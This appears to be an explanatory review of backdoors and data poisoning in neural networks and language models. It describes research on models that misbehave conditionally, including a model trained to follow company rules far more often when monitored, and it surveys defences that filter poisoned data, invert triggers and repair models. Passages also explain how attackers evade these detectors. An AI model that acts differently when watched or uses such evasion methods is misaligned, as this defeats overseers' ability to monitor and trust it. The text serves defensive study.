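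A model can also learn to misbehave only under certain conditions when nobody has chosen a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations. On standard non-programming questions, it gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when up to 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. The training data in both experiments included bad behaviour, so the models didn't develop it from good data alone.

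In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) argue that planted backdoors can't show whether scheming would arise, because the experimenter supplies the behaviour. They gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a goal of helping as many people as possible, a habit of treating rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how monitoring works, but no examples of scheming. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following company rules that conflicted with helping users, such as recommending an expensive plan to customers who didn't need it.

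Every training session was monitored, so if $\pi$ is the model's behaviour and $r$ the reward, training maximised

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, \pi(x)) \mid \text{monitored}\,\big]$$

This expression doesn't include behaviour in unmonitored sessions, so a model that follows the rules only when monitored earns the same reward as one that always follows them. The two outcomes of adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* also earned the same reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model's rate of following the rules was 1 to 18 percentage points higher when it was monitored, depending on the task. Afterwards, it was 43 to 95 points higher.

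Reinforcement learning alone didn't cause this behaviour. After the same training, a control model without the implanted goal and habits didn't show it in two of the three tasks. The control showed some in the third, apparently because it was following policy. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues worded the requests to bring out as much reasoning about monitoring as possible. The behaviour carried over between their three tasks but not to a separate test of self-preservation. They reproduced the result fully in one other model and partly in a second, but not in the Nemotron models they tried.

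## Can poisoned examples be found in the training data?

Later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so a developer would rather find the poisoned examples and delete them before training the final model. Several methods do this well in experiments on image classifiers. Each relies on a side effect that poisoning usually has on a network, and an attacker who knows what that side effect is can often suppress it.

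### Spectral signatures

A small trigger may hardly change a picture's pixels, but it can greatly change the picture's internal representation, the list of numbers that one of the network's later layers computes for it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on this difference. They first train a network on the suspect data. For each class, they then compute the representation $R(x_i)$ of every image, subtract the class average $\hat{R}$, and find the direction $v$ along which the class varies most. Each image gets an outlier score:

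$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

They delete the images with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch.

Suppose a class has 950 clean images and 50 poisoned ones, and that clean representations vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The poisoned images lie 20 units away along one direction. The variance in that direction is then

$$1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 20^2 = 20,$$

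compared with 1 in all the others, so $v$ points from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. A typical clean image scores about 1 or 2, and a typical poisoned one about 360. With only one poisoned image in 1,000, the variance in that direction would be 1.4. If the clean images varied slightly more in some other direction, perhaps because of lighting, $v$ would point there instead and the filter would miss the poison.

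Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the squared distance between the clean and poisoned averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. The guarantee requires the averages to be about $11\sigma$ apart at 5% poison and about $77\sigma$ apart at 0.1%. The filter may still succeed at smaller distances.

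The developer also has to guess how many images are poisoned. If the guess is 250, the method deletes the top 375 images in every class, because the developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose. In a dataset with ten classes, that discards 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The filter usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% of an unpoisoned network. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, so the method needs the network to amplify the trigger first.

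An attacker can defeat the filter by keeping poisoned images close to the target class in the network's representation, as the hidden trigger attack described earlier does. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter was given the right class and could flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned ones. A random choice of 135 would have caught about 17, so the poisoned images must have looked more typical of the class than many clean ones.

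### Activation clustering

A poisoned stop sign labelled "speed limit" still looks like a stop sign, so it should activate different parts of the network from a real speed-limit sign. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) use this difference to split each class in two. They compress the activations of the network's last hidden layer to ten numbers per example and run k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres, here two.

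K-means splits every class, including clean ones, so the developer has to decide whether a cluster is suspicious. In these experiments, the best test was to train a new model without the cluster and then use it to classify the cluster. The new model mostly gives examples in a clean cluster their original label, but it mostly classifies poisoned stop signs as "stop". Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes less computation. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas most classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A person can also look at the clusters. In one set of film reviews, the attacker's signature was among the most typical words of the smaller cluster.

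With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews.

Later tests were much less favourable. In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, which proposes a rival detector, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly with 10% of the data poisoned. On average, activation clustering found 6.6% of the poisoned images and spectral signatures found 10.7%. Activation clustering found none of the BadNets images. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the high poison rate caused the failure. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, as many as a whole class, so the poisoned images no longer form the smaller cluster. But activation clustering also found almost nothing at a poison rate of 0.5%.

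Very subtle triggers can also make poisoned examples hard to find. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clean and poisoned representations don't separate well when the trigger on CIFAR-10 is a single pixel. Spectral signatures did better in Tran and colleagues' experiments, some of which used single-pixel triggers.

### Anti-backdoor learning

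Networks usually learn a trigger faster than they learn to recognise objects. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) observed this with all nine attacks they tried on CIFAR-10. In six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. One of the nine was BadNets, which networks learned slowly in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues didn't use data augmentation, which may explain why their networks learned it faster.

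Deleting the images with the lowest loss isn't enough, because the network learns some poisoned images slowly, and some attacks need only 50 or 100. Li and colleagues instead use a few poisoned images to make the network unlearn the trigger. In the first stage, they minimise a modified loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell\,\big], \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

Training lowers an image's loss $\ell$ as usual while it is above 0.5. Below 0.5, the sign of the training objective flips, so training raises the loss. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the image's label a probability of about 61%. The loss on clean images tends to stay near 0.5, but the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that for many of them it ends up below 0.5.

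The developer then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In the second stage, training lowers the loss on the remaining images and raises it on this 1%. Since the poisoned images share a trigger and a label, unlearning a few of them weakens the link between trigger and label for all of them. Li and colleagues report that the method works even when half the data is poisoned.

The method depends on the trigger being easy to learn. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, it isolated 90% of the poisoned BadNets images but only 0.2% of those from the Input-aware attack. Networks take longer to learn that attack's varied triggers, so the loss on its images doesn't fall early.

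### Confusion training

The methods described so far rely on differences between poisoned and clean examples that arise by themselves during training. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that defenders should use their control over training to create such a difference. Their method, confusion training, needs a small set of trusted clean images, normally 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

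One detection method starts with a network trained on the suspect data and continues training it on a mix of that data and trusted images, with much more weight on the trusted images. The trusted images have random wrong labels, which change at every step so that the network can't memorise them. A trusted photograph of a stop sign might be labelled "warning" at one step and "yield" at another. This destroys the network's ability to recognise signs. But none of the trusted images contains a yellow square, so the random labels don't contradict the rule that a yellow square means "speed limit".

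Afterwards, the network gets most clean training images wrong but still gives poisoned ones the attacker's label. The developer flags every image whose label the network still predicts. In practice, Qi and colleagues run several rounds, discarding the images with the highest loss each time so that poisoned images make up a larger share of those that remain.

They compared the method with earlier defences on CIFAR-10, usually choosing the lowest poison rate at which each attack still worked well. The table gives the share of poisoned images that three of the methods found. Anti-backdoor learning isn't designed to find them all, so the last column gives the ASR after using it.

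| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Confusion training | ASR after anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |
| Blended | 91.8% | 65.6% | 100% | 6.9% |
| WaNet | 87.2% | 94.8% | 96.5% | 22.1% |
| SSBA | 94.7% | 93.1% | 100% | 99.6% |
| TaCT | 25.3% | 0% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 1.1% | 0% | 96.0% | 99.9% |

TaCT and Adap-Patch add the trigger to some training images but leave those images' labels correct. The network then can't rely on the trigger alone, so it learns the backdoor more slowly and represents poisoned images more like clean ones. This weakens all the older methods in the table.

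Detection rates alone can also make a method look better than it is. Spectral signatures found 87% of the images poisoned by WaNet but also discarded 48% of the clean ones. Anti-backdoor learning can harm a model even when the training data contains no poison, probably because it unlearns genuine images. On a clean traffic-sign dataset, it lowered accuracy from 97% to 84%.

Confusion training flagged at most 3.5% of the clean images in these CIFAR-10 tests. On ImageNet, with 1% of the data poisoned, it found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images and flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. A developer can clean a dataset with a small network and then train a larger one on the cleaned data.

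With only 250 trusted images, the method flagged up to 21% of the clean data and found 84% of the Adap-Patch images. It often failed with two of the four network architectures tested, apparently because they were harder to train. It also assumes that a network can still learn the trigger after losing the ability to recognise ordinary content. Qi and colleagues challenged this assumption with an attack that makes the network answer with the class after the correct one, so it has to recognise the object first. Detection fell to 87%. With image rotation as the trigger, which adds no unusual pattern, it fell to 84%. Retraining still cut the ASR to 6% and 7%, but there is no proof that a better attack won't defeat the method.

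### When is a trigger just a feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no method can detect poisoned examples without assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger can be identical to a natural feature.

Take a set of 10,000 farm photographs in which 50 animals wear a bell, all of them goats. Perhaps the local farmers put bells on their goats. Or perhaps an attacker edited bells into 50 goat photographs, so that the model would later mistake any animal with a bell for a goat. Every label is correct in both cases, and the two datasets could be identical. If $D(S)$ is the set of photographs that a detector flags in dataset $S$, then

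$$S_{\text{honest}} = S_{\text{poisoned}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D(S_{\text{honest}}) = D(S_{\text{poisoned}})$$

A detector that flags the 50 photographs deletes honest data in the first case, and one that doesn't flag them misses the attack in the second. More computing power can't help with this, but it can help to have more information, such as a record of who supplied each photograph or trusted pictures from other farms where dogs also wear bells.

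Khaddaj and colleagues carried out a similar attack on ImageNet. They pasted realistic hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged, and the resulting model was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to another picture. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an unpoisoned ImageNet model predict "tennis ball". Tao and colleagues had trouble separating such cases with activation clustering, which gave similar scores to clean image sets and sets that included natural triggers.

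This argument doesn't rule out useful detectors, since many real triggers differ from natural features. It also doesn't contradict Manoj and Blum's proof that filtering and robust learning are nearly equivalent, because they assume the learner knows which triggers are possible. But every defence has to make some assumption. For example, training models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote works well only if the useful features appear in more examples than the attacker can poison.

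### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure the strength of a feature $\phi$ by how much one more example of it helps the model:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Here $g_\phi(k)$ is the model's average margin on images with the feature when the training set contains $k$ other such images. The margin measures how strongly the model favours an image's label in the dataset. Suppose the average margin on a bell photograph is 1.0 when the training set contains 20 others, and 1.2 when it contains 21. The bell's strength is then 0.2. A water trough that also appears in 50 photographs, with all kinds of animals, might have a strength of 0.01, because it barely helps predict the label.

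Khaddaj and colleagues estimated these effects by training 100,000 small networks, generally on random halves of CIFAR-10, and using the results to calculate how much each training image affects the margin on every other image. Each poisoned image strongly increases the margin on the others, because the network learns the same link between trigger and label from all of them. The detector therefore searches for a group of images with an unusually large effect on one another. Finding the best group would take too long, so the detector runs 1,000 approximate searches for each of several group sizes and gives high scores to images that often appear in the groups it finds. The developer then deletes the highest-scoring 10% or so of images and retrains the network.

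In eight tests, where the poisoned images had either changed or correct labels, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 11% and 76% without a defence. After filtering, it was between 83% and 85%, about the same as on clean images. Filtering lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier method based on the assumption that training on poisoned images doesn't help the model with clean ones, did as well in six of the tests and lowered clean accuracy less. It did worse in two clean-label tests, where the model can still learn about the real class from poisoned images.

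In one test with 2,500 poisoned images, the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature failed at first. The trigger worked very well, but its measured strength was close to zero because a random half of the data still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding one more made almost no difference. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead of half. But they knew which images were poisoned, and without that knowledge a defender wouldn't have known that anything was wrong.

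In the farm example, this detector would flag the bells whether or not anyone had attacked the data. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, reasoning that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would itself make a better trigger. That makes sense for security, but deleting such features can make the model less useful. Their example of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog, and a model trained without pictures of that breed might no longer recognise it.

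### Filtering and rewriting text

Some of these methods also apply to labelled text and code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies spectral signatures in models of code. Every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned, and the paper adds that a developer could prefer the poisoned model to a clean one. But most text used to train language models has no class labels, so a developer can't look for unusual examples within each class. Training 100,000 models to compare their answers would also take far too much compute.

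A developer can rewrite all the training examples instead of deciding which to delete. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, do this with fine-tuning data. For each example, their method finds similar texts in a trusted collection and gives them to a second language model, which writes a safe version of the example. Rewriting can remove a trigger by changing the wording, and can replace the harmful answer the attacker wanted the model to learn.

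They tested five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Rewriting with the trusted texts reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, compared with 40.2% for rewriting without them and 49.0% for the best defence that didn't use rewriting. That still leaves the attacker with a usable backdoor, and the rate on the largest model was 45%. In a timed test, rewriting made the whole process take 38% longer. Models trained on rewritten data did at least as well on standard benchmarks on average.

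The method also helped against poisoned data that had no trigger. When 2% of 5,000 training examples were harmful, the largest model's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 2% to 72%. Rewriting the data before training limited the rate to 33%.

Poison that looks like ordinary prose is harder to filter. The word filter of He and colleagues failed on rephrased news stories, and Halloran and Bhatt leave subtle poison without an explicit trigger to future work. A rewriter that preserves facts could also preserve the attacker's rule in the declaration-based documents from the previous section. To remove the rule, it would have to recognize that the command in the rule is dangerous. The Terminator example is even harder, because the added texts contain nothing harmful to rewrite.

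A filter can be useful without catching every poisoned document. The gibberish attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so removing 60% of the 250 would have stopped it. But an attacker who expected this could publish 625 documents, and 250 would get through.

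## Can a finished model be checked for a backdoor and repaired?

The filters in the previous section need the training data, but someone who downloads or buys a model usually gets only its weights. They can still search for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor, a method known as trigger inversion, or look for traces of a backdoor in the weights. Both methods have done well in large tests, though mainly on the kinds of backdoor they were built to find. Repairing a model is harder, because nobody can test a repair against a trigger they don't know.

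### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the best-known method of trigger inversion, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. To make a clean sign-reading model answer "speed limit" for every sign, an attacker would have to cover a large part of each picture. If the model has a backdoor, a small yellow square is enough. For each label, the method therefore looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model give every image that label, then checks whether any of these patterns is abnormally small.

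A pattern has two parts. The mask $m$ gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1, which sets how much of the original pixel the pattern replaces, and $\Delta$ contains the new colours. Applying the pattern to an image $x$ gives

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

For each possible target label $y_t$, the search minimises

$$\ell\big(f(A(x, m, \Delta)),\, y_t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images. The left-hand term is small if the model gives the label $y_t$ when the pattern is present. The right-hand term is the sum of the mask's values, so it penalises large patterns. The search adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

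This produces one pattern size $s_i$ for each label. If $M$ is the median size, the anomaly index of label $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - M|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}_j\,|s_j - M|}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median.

Suppose a model has ten labels with pattern sizes of 12, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 74, 77 and 80. The median is 69, and the median distance from it is 6, so the denominator is about 8.9. The label whose pattern size is 12 has an index of $57/8.9$, or 6.4, while the label with the next smallest pattern has an index of 1.0.

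Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models were all below 2. In the four models with BadNets backdoors, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly similar. The other two were backdoored with an attack that designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. In those models, the search found patterns that worked just as well as the real trigger but were in a different part of the picture, with masks less than a sixth the size of the attacker's.

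The search can be slow because it has to run once for each label. It took 5.2 hours for a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels. Stopping early on unpromising labels cut this to 1.3 hours.

### Errors in both directions

In that face-recognition model, Neural Cleanse flagged the right label and 23 others. The threshold makes some false alarms likely. If the pattern sizes of clean labels follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% will fall more than two standard deviations below the median, or about 29 of 1,283 labels. For a clean model with ten independent labels, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 21%. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that a threshold of 2 sometimes gave very high false-alarm rates.

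Some false alarms come from legitimate features the model learned. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a search on a CIFAR-10 model that produced an airplane-like pattern, and this pattern made the model answer "airplane". Such a pattern can work almost perfectly for a class that nobody poisoned. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

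A higher threshold reduces false alarms but doesn't help find triggers that aren't small patches. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) used a threshold of 7 and searched each pair of classes separately. This caught the backdoored pairs in most attacks but failed on WaNet, which bends the image slightly. With WaNet, the patterns it found were small for both clean and backdoored pairs. Wang, Mei and colleagues explain in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that such methods assume a fixed pattern of pixels, so they miss triggers such as a change of style.

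An attacker can also exploit the outlier rule. The tests in *Neural Cleanse* show several ways to do this:

- **A larger trigger.** In the traffic-sign model, the target label no longer stood out once the square covered more than about 19% of the picture.
- **Several target labels.** With backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels, small patterns were too common to count as outliers. The search still recovered every trigger, so a person looking at the patterns could have noticed them.
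- **A trigger for one class only.** If the trigger works only on stop signs, a pattern that has to work on all signs may miss it. The tester can search every pair of labels instead, but 43 labels make 1,806 ordered pairs.

Attackers can also target the search. The search follows gradients, which show how the model's output changes as the pattern changes. The final TrojAI report, by Reese and colleagues, describes an attack called GRASP that alters how the output changes near the trigger. GRASP evaded gradient-based searches without weakening the backdoor.

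### Making a new trigger without the old one

A tester doesn't need to recover the attacker's exact trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, made working triggers for poisoned models without seeing the original trigger or any training data.

They began with adversarial examples, images altered until the model gives a wrong answer. For an ordinary network, the alterations usually look like meaningless noise. Sun and colleagues therefore built a smoothed version of the poisoned model $f$. It adds random noise $\delta$ to an image many times, cleans up each copy with a denoising network $D$, and returns the most common answer:

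$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(D(x+\delta)) = c\big]$$

Tiny pixel changes have little effect on this model, so an alteration that fools it has to be larger and tends to look meaningful to people. When the model had a backdoor, the altered images contained dense patches of colour, often in the hidden trigger's colours. A person then chose a suspicious patch and either cut it out or made a plain square of the same colour.

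These new triggers worked on other images about as well as the original, and sometimes better. The same procedure did not break clean classifiers, so the weakness it found is not one that every network has. Anyone with a copy of a poisoned model can therefore attack it, not just the person who poisoned it.

The method works for patches, but not directly for blended, warped or filtered images. It also relies on human judgement, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their own experience may have helped them choose good patches. They still see the human role as an advantage, because an attacker could design a trigger to fool an automatic detector. In a user study, the method helped other people recognise poisoned models.

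### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for a backdoor in the model's weights, without running the model. The tester collects many models known to be clean or backdoored and calculates numbers from each one's weights, such as averages, extremes and measures of how the weights vary together. The tester then trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish the two groups by these numbers.

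Some backdoors can be detected from the weights of the final layer. If a trigger sends every kind of input to one class, the final layer has to map a very wide range of internal features to that class, so the weights leading to it tend to have an unusually large sum. One TrojAI team tested for this with Dixon's Q, which divides the gap between the largest value and the next largest by the full range. If nine classes have sums that range from 1 to 2 and the tenth has a sum of 5, then $Q = (5-2)/(5-1) = 0.75$, and the tenth class is suspicious.

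Comparing whole networks is harder because the neurons in a layer can be in any order. Swapping two of them, along with their connections, moves the weights to new positions but leaves the model's answers unchanged. Weights in the same position can therefore have different roles in two models trained from scratch. Another team dealt with this by sorting the weights in each layer by size. On small digit-recognition networks, sorting raised the AUROC (here, the chance that a random backdoored model scores as more suspicious than a random clean one) from 54% to 87%.

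Sorting isn't needed if all the models are fine-tuned versions of the same original, because their neurons are still in the same order. The tester can subtract the original weights and look at what changed. On one set of fine-tuned image classifiers, sorting lowered the AUROC from 100% to 80% because it discarded useful information about position.

Weight analysis tends to become less accurate as models grow. Suppose the trigger has to add 3 to a model's total, as in the three-weight example. If it acts through one weight, that weight must change by 3, which is easy to notice. If it acts equally through 10,000 weights, each must change by only 0.0003, which can be too small to distinguish from the normal differences between models. A larger model also gives the classifier more numbers, so it needs more example models to avoid learning accidental patterns. Reese and colleagues found that detection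 was less accurate for larger models when the data and type of trigger stayed the same, but they caution that the models also differed in architecture.

Detectors trained on example models have trouble with unfamiliar architectures even when they don't use the weights. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors that classify a model by its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. On traffic-sign models, the detectors had AUROCs of 92% to 98% for a simple network like those used to train them, but only 47% to 54%, about as good as guessing, for an unfamiliar network called MobileNetV2. The paper's own method trains the detector to ignore differences between architectures. This improved detection on unfamiliar ones by up to 42.5%, but the tester still has to train clean and backdoored models on similar data.

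### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI gave backdoor detectors a harder test than most published experiments. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the programme in 2020. Its test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks ranging from recognising traffic signs to detecting malware. The largest were language models with 9 billion parameters.

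In each round, research teams received some labelled models for developing a detector. They then submitted their software to NIST, the US standards agency, which tested it on hidden models. The tests ran on machines with no internet access, so the researchers couldn't examine the hidden models or adjust the detector by hand. NIST also held back another set of models to check whether teams were learning about the test set through repeated submissions. Early image rounds released about 1,000 labelled models, but some later rounds released only a handful.

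False alarms were a major problem throughout. A detector can mistake an ordinary classification error for a backdoor, or find an adversarial pattern that works on a clean model. The test teams tried to reduce both problems by training accurate models that resisted adversarial examples. Natural backdoors also caused false alarms.

The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in several rounds. Their trigger-inversion category also includes some methods that look for other unusual behaviour.

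| Task and date of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 96% | 96% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 99% | 86% |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 75% | 93% |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 72% | 71% |
| Language models, April 2024 | Not listed | 100% |

In the two object-detection rounds, the performance of weight analysis depended heavily on the test conditions. The first round used two architectures and one dataset, so a classifier could learn what a clean model of that kind looked like. The second had more varied models, and weight analysis did much worse. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for the larger models in later rounds.

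As with run-time detection, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. If one in 1,000 downloaded models has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

### Why detectors did not carry over

A detector for images can't be applied directly to text, because it relies on making small changes, such as brightening a pixel slightly, and measuring their effect, and a word can't be changed gradually into another word. PICCOLO, a detector developed in the programme, replaces each unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which can change smoothly. The search may end on a mixture that isn't a real word, such as 30% of one word and 20% of another, so PICCOLO takes the most likely words and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive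 to any of them.

In an object detector, the search for a trigger has to consider which object to attack, which class to turn it into, and which of the model's many bounding boxes to target. Existing methods took an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising boxes. But some patches also fool normally trained detectors more than half the time, and many of the real triggers ODSCAN recovered worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Success rates alone couldn't distinguish these patches from real triggers, so ODSCAN also had to compare the model's confidence.

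Reese and colleagues ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from all three. Several did well on their own round but poorly on the others, although one team's later detectors worked more broadly. Many detectors did better on the released models than on the hidden ones. A later version of one detector did worse on the released models and better on the hidden ones, a sign that it relied less on details of its training examples. Scores on the main test were not noticeably better than on the held-back set, so repeated submissions don't seem to have revealed much about the main test.

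### Scanning language models for the attacker's answer

A language model has too many possible trigger phrases to try, so BAIT, a scanner from TrojAI, searches for the attacker's answer instead.

Suppose a trigger makes a model write "Click this link for more information". During training, the model learns to connect the trigger with this sentence and to predict each word of the sentence from the words before it. If a tester gives the model an ordinary prompt and starts its answer with "Click", the model may therefore complete the attacker's sentence even without the trigger. A clean model's continuation should depend more on the prompt.

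BAIT tries each word piece in the vocabulary as the start of an answer. With $N$ ordinary prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and an answer that begins $v_1, \dots, v_i$, it calculates the average probability of each possible next piece $v$:

$$\bar{p}(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P\big(v \mid x_j, v_1, \dots, v_i\big)$$

It then adds likely pieces and repeats the calculation. A sentence that stays highly probable at every step, whatever the prompt, is suspicious. A vocabulary of 50,000 pieces gives only 50,000 starting points, compared with 125 trillion possible three-piece triggers.

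In tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged an AUROC of 98%, compared with 61% for five methods that searched for the trigger and the answer together. Three of the models were closed and accessible to the team only through OpenAI's service. BAIT also scored 100% in TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024, as did a method that looks for unusually well-memorised sequences.

That round had only 12 hidden models. If six were clean, a detector that falsely flags 39% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the six. The backdoors also suited BAIT, because each produced a fixed sentence of 5 to 20 words. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no fixed sentence to find, because the code varies with the request.

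This helps explain why Reese and colleagues report perfect scores but still describe backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem. The trigger also does not have to be a fixed phrase. Other TrojAI researchers have edited a model's weights to plant a backdoor triggered by the topic of computer science.

### Pruning, retraining and unlearning

Once a tester has found a likely trigger, they can try to remove the backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* compares several ways of doing this.

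Pruning switches off the neurons that respond much more strongly to images with the recovered trigger than to clean ones. In the traffic-sign model, the most responsive 1% of neurons in one layer were enough to activate the backdoor, but Wang and colleagues had to remove about 30% to stop it, because other neurons could also activate it. This lowered accuracy on clean images by five percentage points. In a face-recognition model, pruning a small layer near the end cut accuracy from 98% to 81%, whereas pruning an earlier layer stopped the backdoor with a loss of less than one point.

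Pruning can also give false reassurance if the recovered trigger differs from the real one. In one of the models with a trigger designed to excite particular neurons, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the success rate of the recovered trigger to 10%. The attacker's original trigger, which a real defender would not have had to test, still worked 87% of the time.

Another option is to retrain the model on clean data, though in the three-weight model this leaves the trigger's weight unchanged. Unlearning avoids this problem by adding the recovered trigger to some of the images and keeping their correct labels. Because $x_3 = 1$ in those examples, each wrong answer lowers the trigger's weight.

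Wang and colleagues usually retrained the model for one pass over a tenth of the original training data. For unlearning, they added the recovered trigger to a fifth of these images. The table shows how often the attacker's original trigger worked afterwards.

| Model | ASR before repair | After clean retraining | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, BadNets | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% |
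| Faces (1,283 people), BadNets | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% |
| Faces (65 people), BadNets | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Faces, neuron-based square | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Faces, neuron-based watermark | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |

Clean retraining hardly affected the BadNets backdoors, but it nearly removed the ones that depended on a few specially chosen neurons. Unlearning worked much better overall and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 points. But it can remove only backdoors whose triggers the search has found. When nine triggers in different positions led to the same label, one round of searching and unlearning removed just one. Three rounds reduced the success rates of all nine to below 5%, but a defender who didn't know how many triggers there were wouldn't know when to stop.

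Some repair methods don't need a recovered trigger. SEAM, from the TrojAI programme, trains the model on clean images with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task. Confusion training also uses random labels, but there the backdoor is expected to survive. The difference is probably that confusion training includes some of the suspect data, so the model keeps training on the trigger, while SEAM uses only clean data.

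### What repair costs

A method that wrecks a model also stops its backdoor, so TrojAI scored repairs on both security and usefulness. For a backdoored model, its fidelity score is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the score is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. For a clean model, only the accuracy factor counts.

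In a round with image classifiers, simple pruning left an attack success rate of 24% and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. Another method worked much better. It kept the model's weights unchanged and added a second network to correct the model's internal activations. With 300 clean images for comparison, it reduced the attack success rate to 7%, and clean models remained 98% accurate. The second network was trained on 288 other models, half of them with patch triggers, so its training included many backdoors like the ones in the test.

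Language models proved much harder to repair. The accuracy part of their score came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On the leaderboard in late December 2024, the entry with the highest fidelity, 0.52, still left the backdoors working 66% of the time on average. Another entry lowered the attack success rate to 41%, but its models scored only 25% on MMLU, the same as random guessing among four answers.

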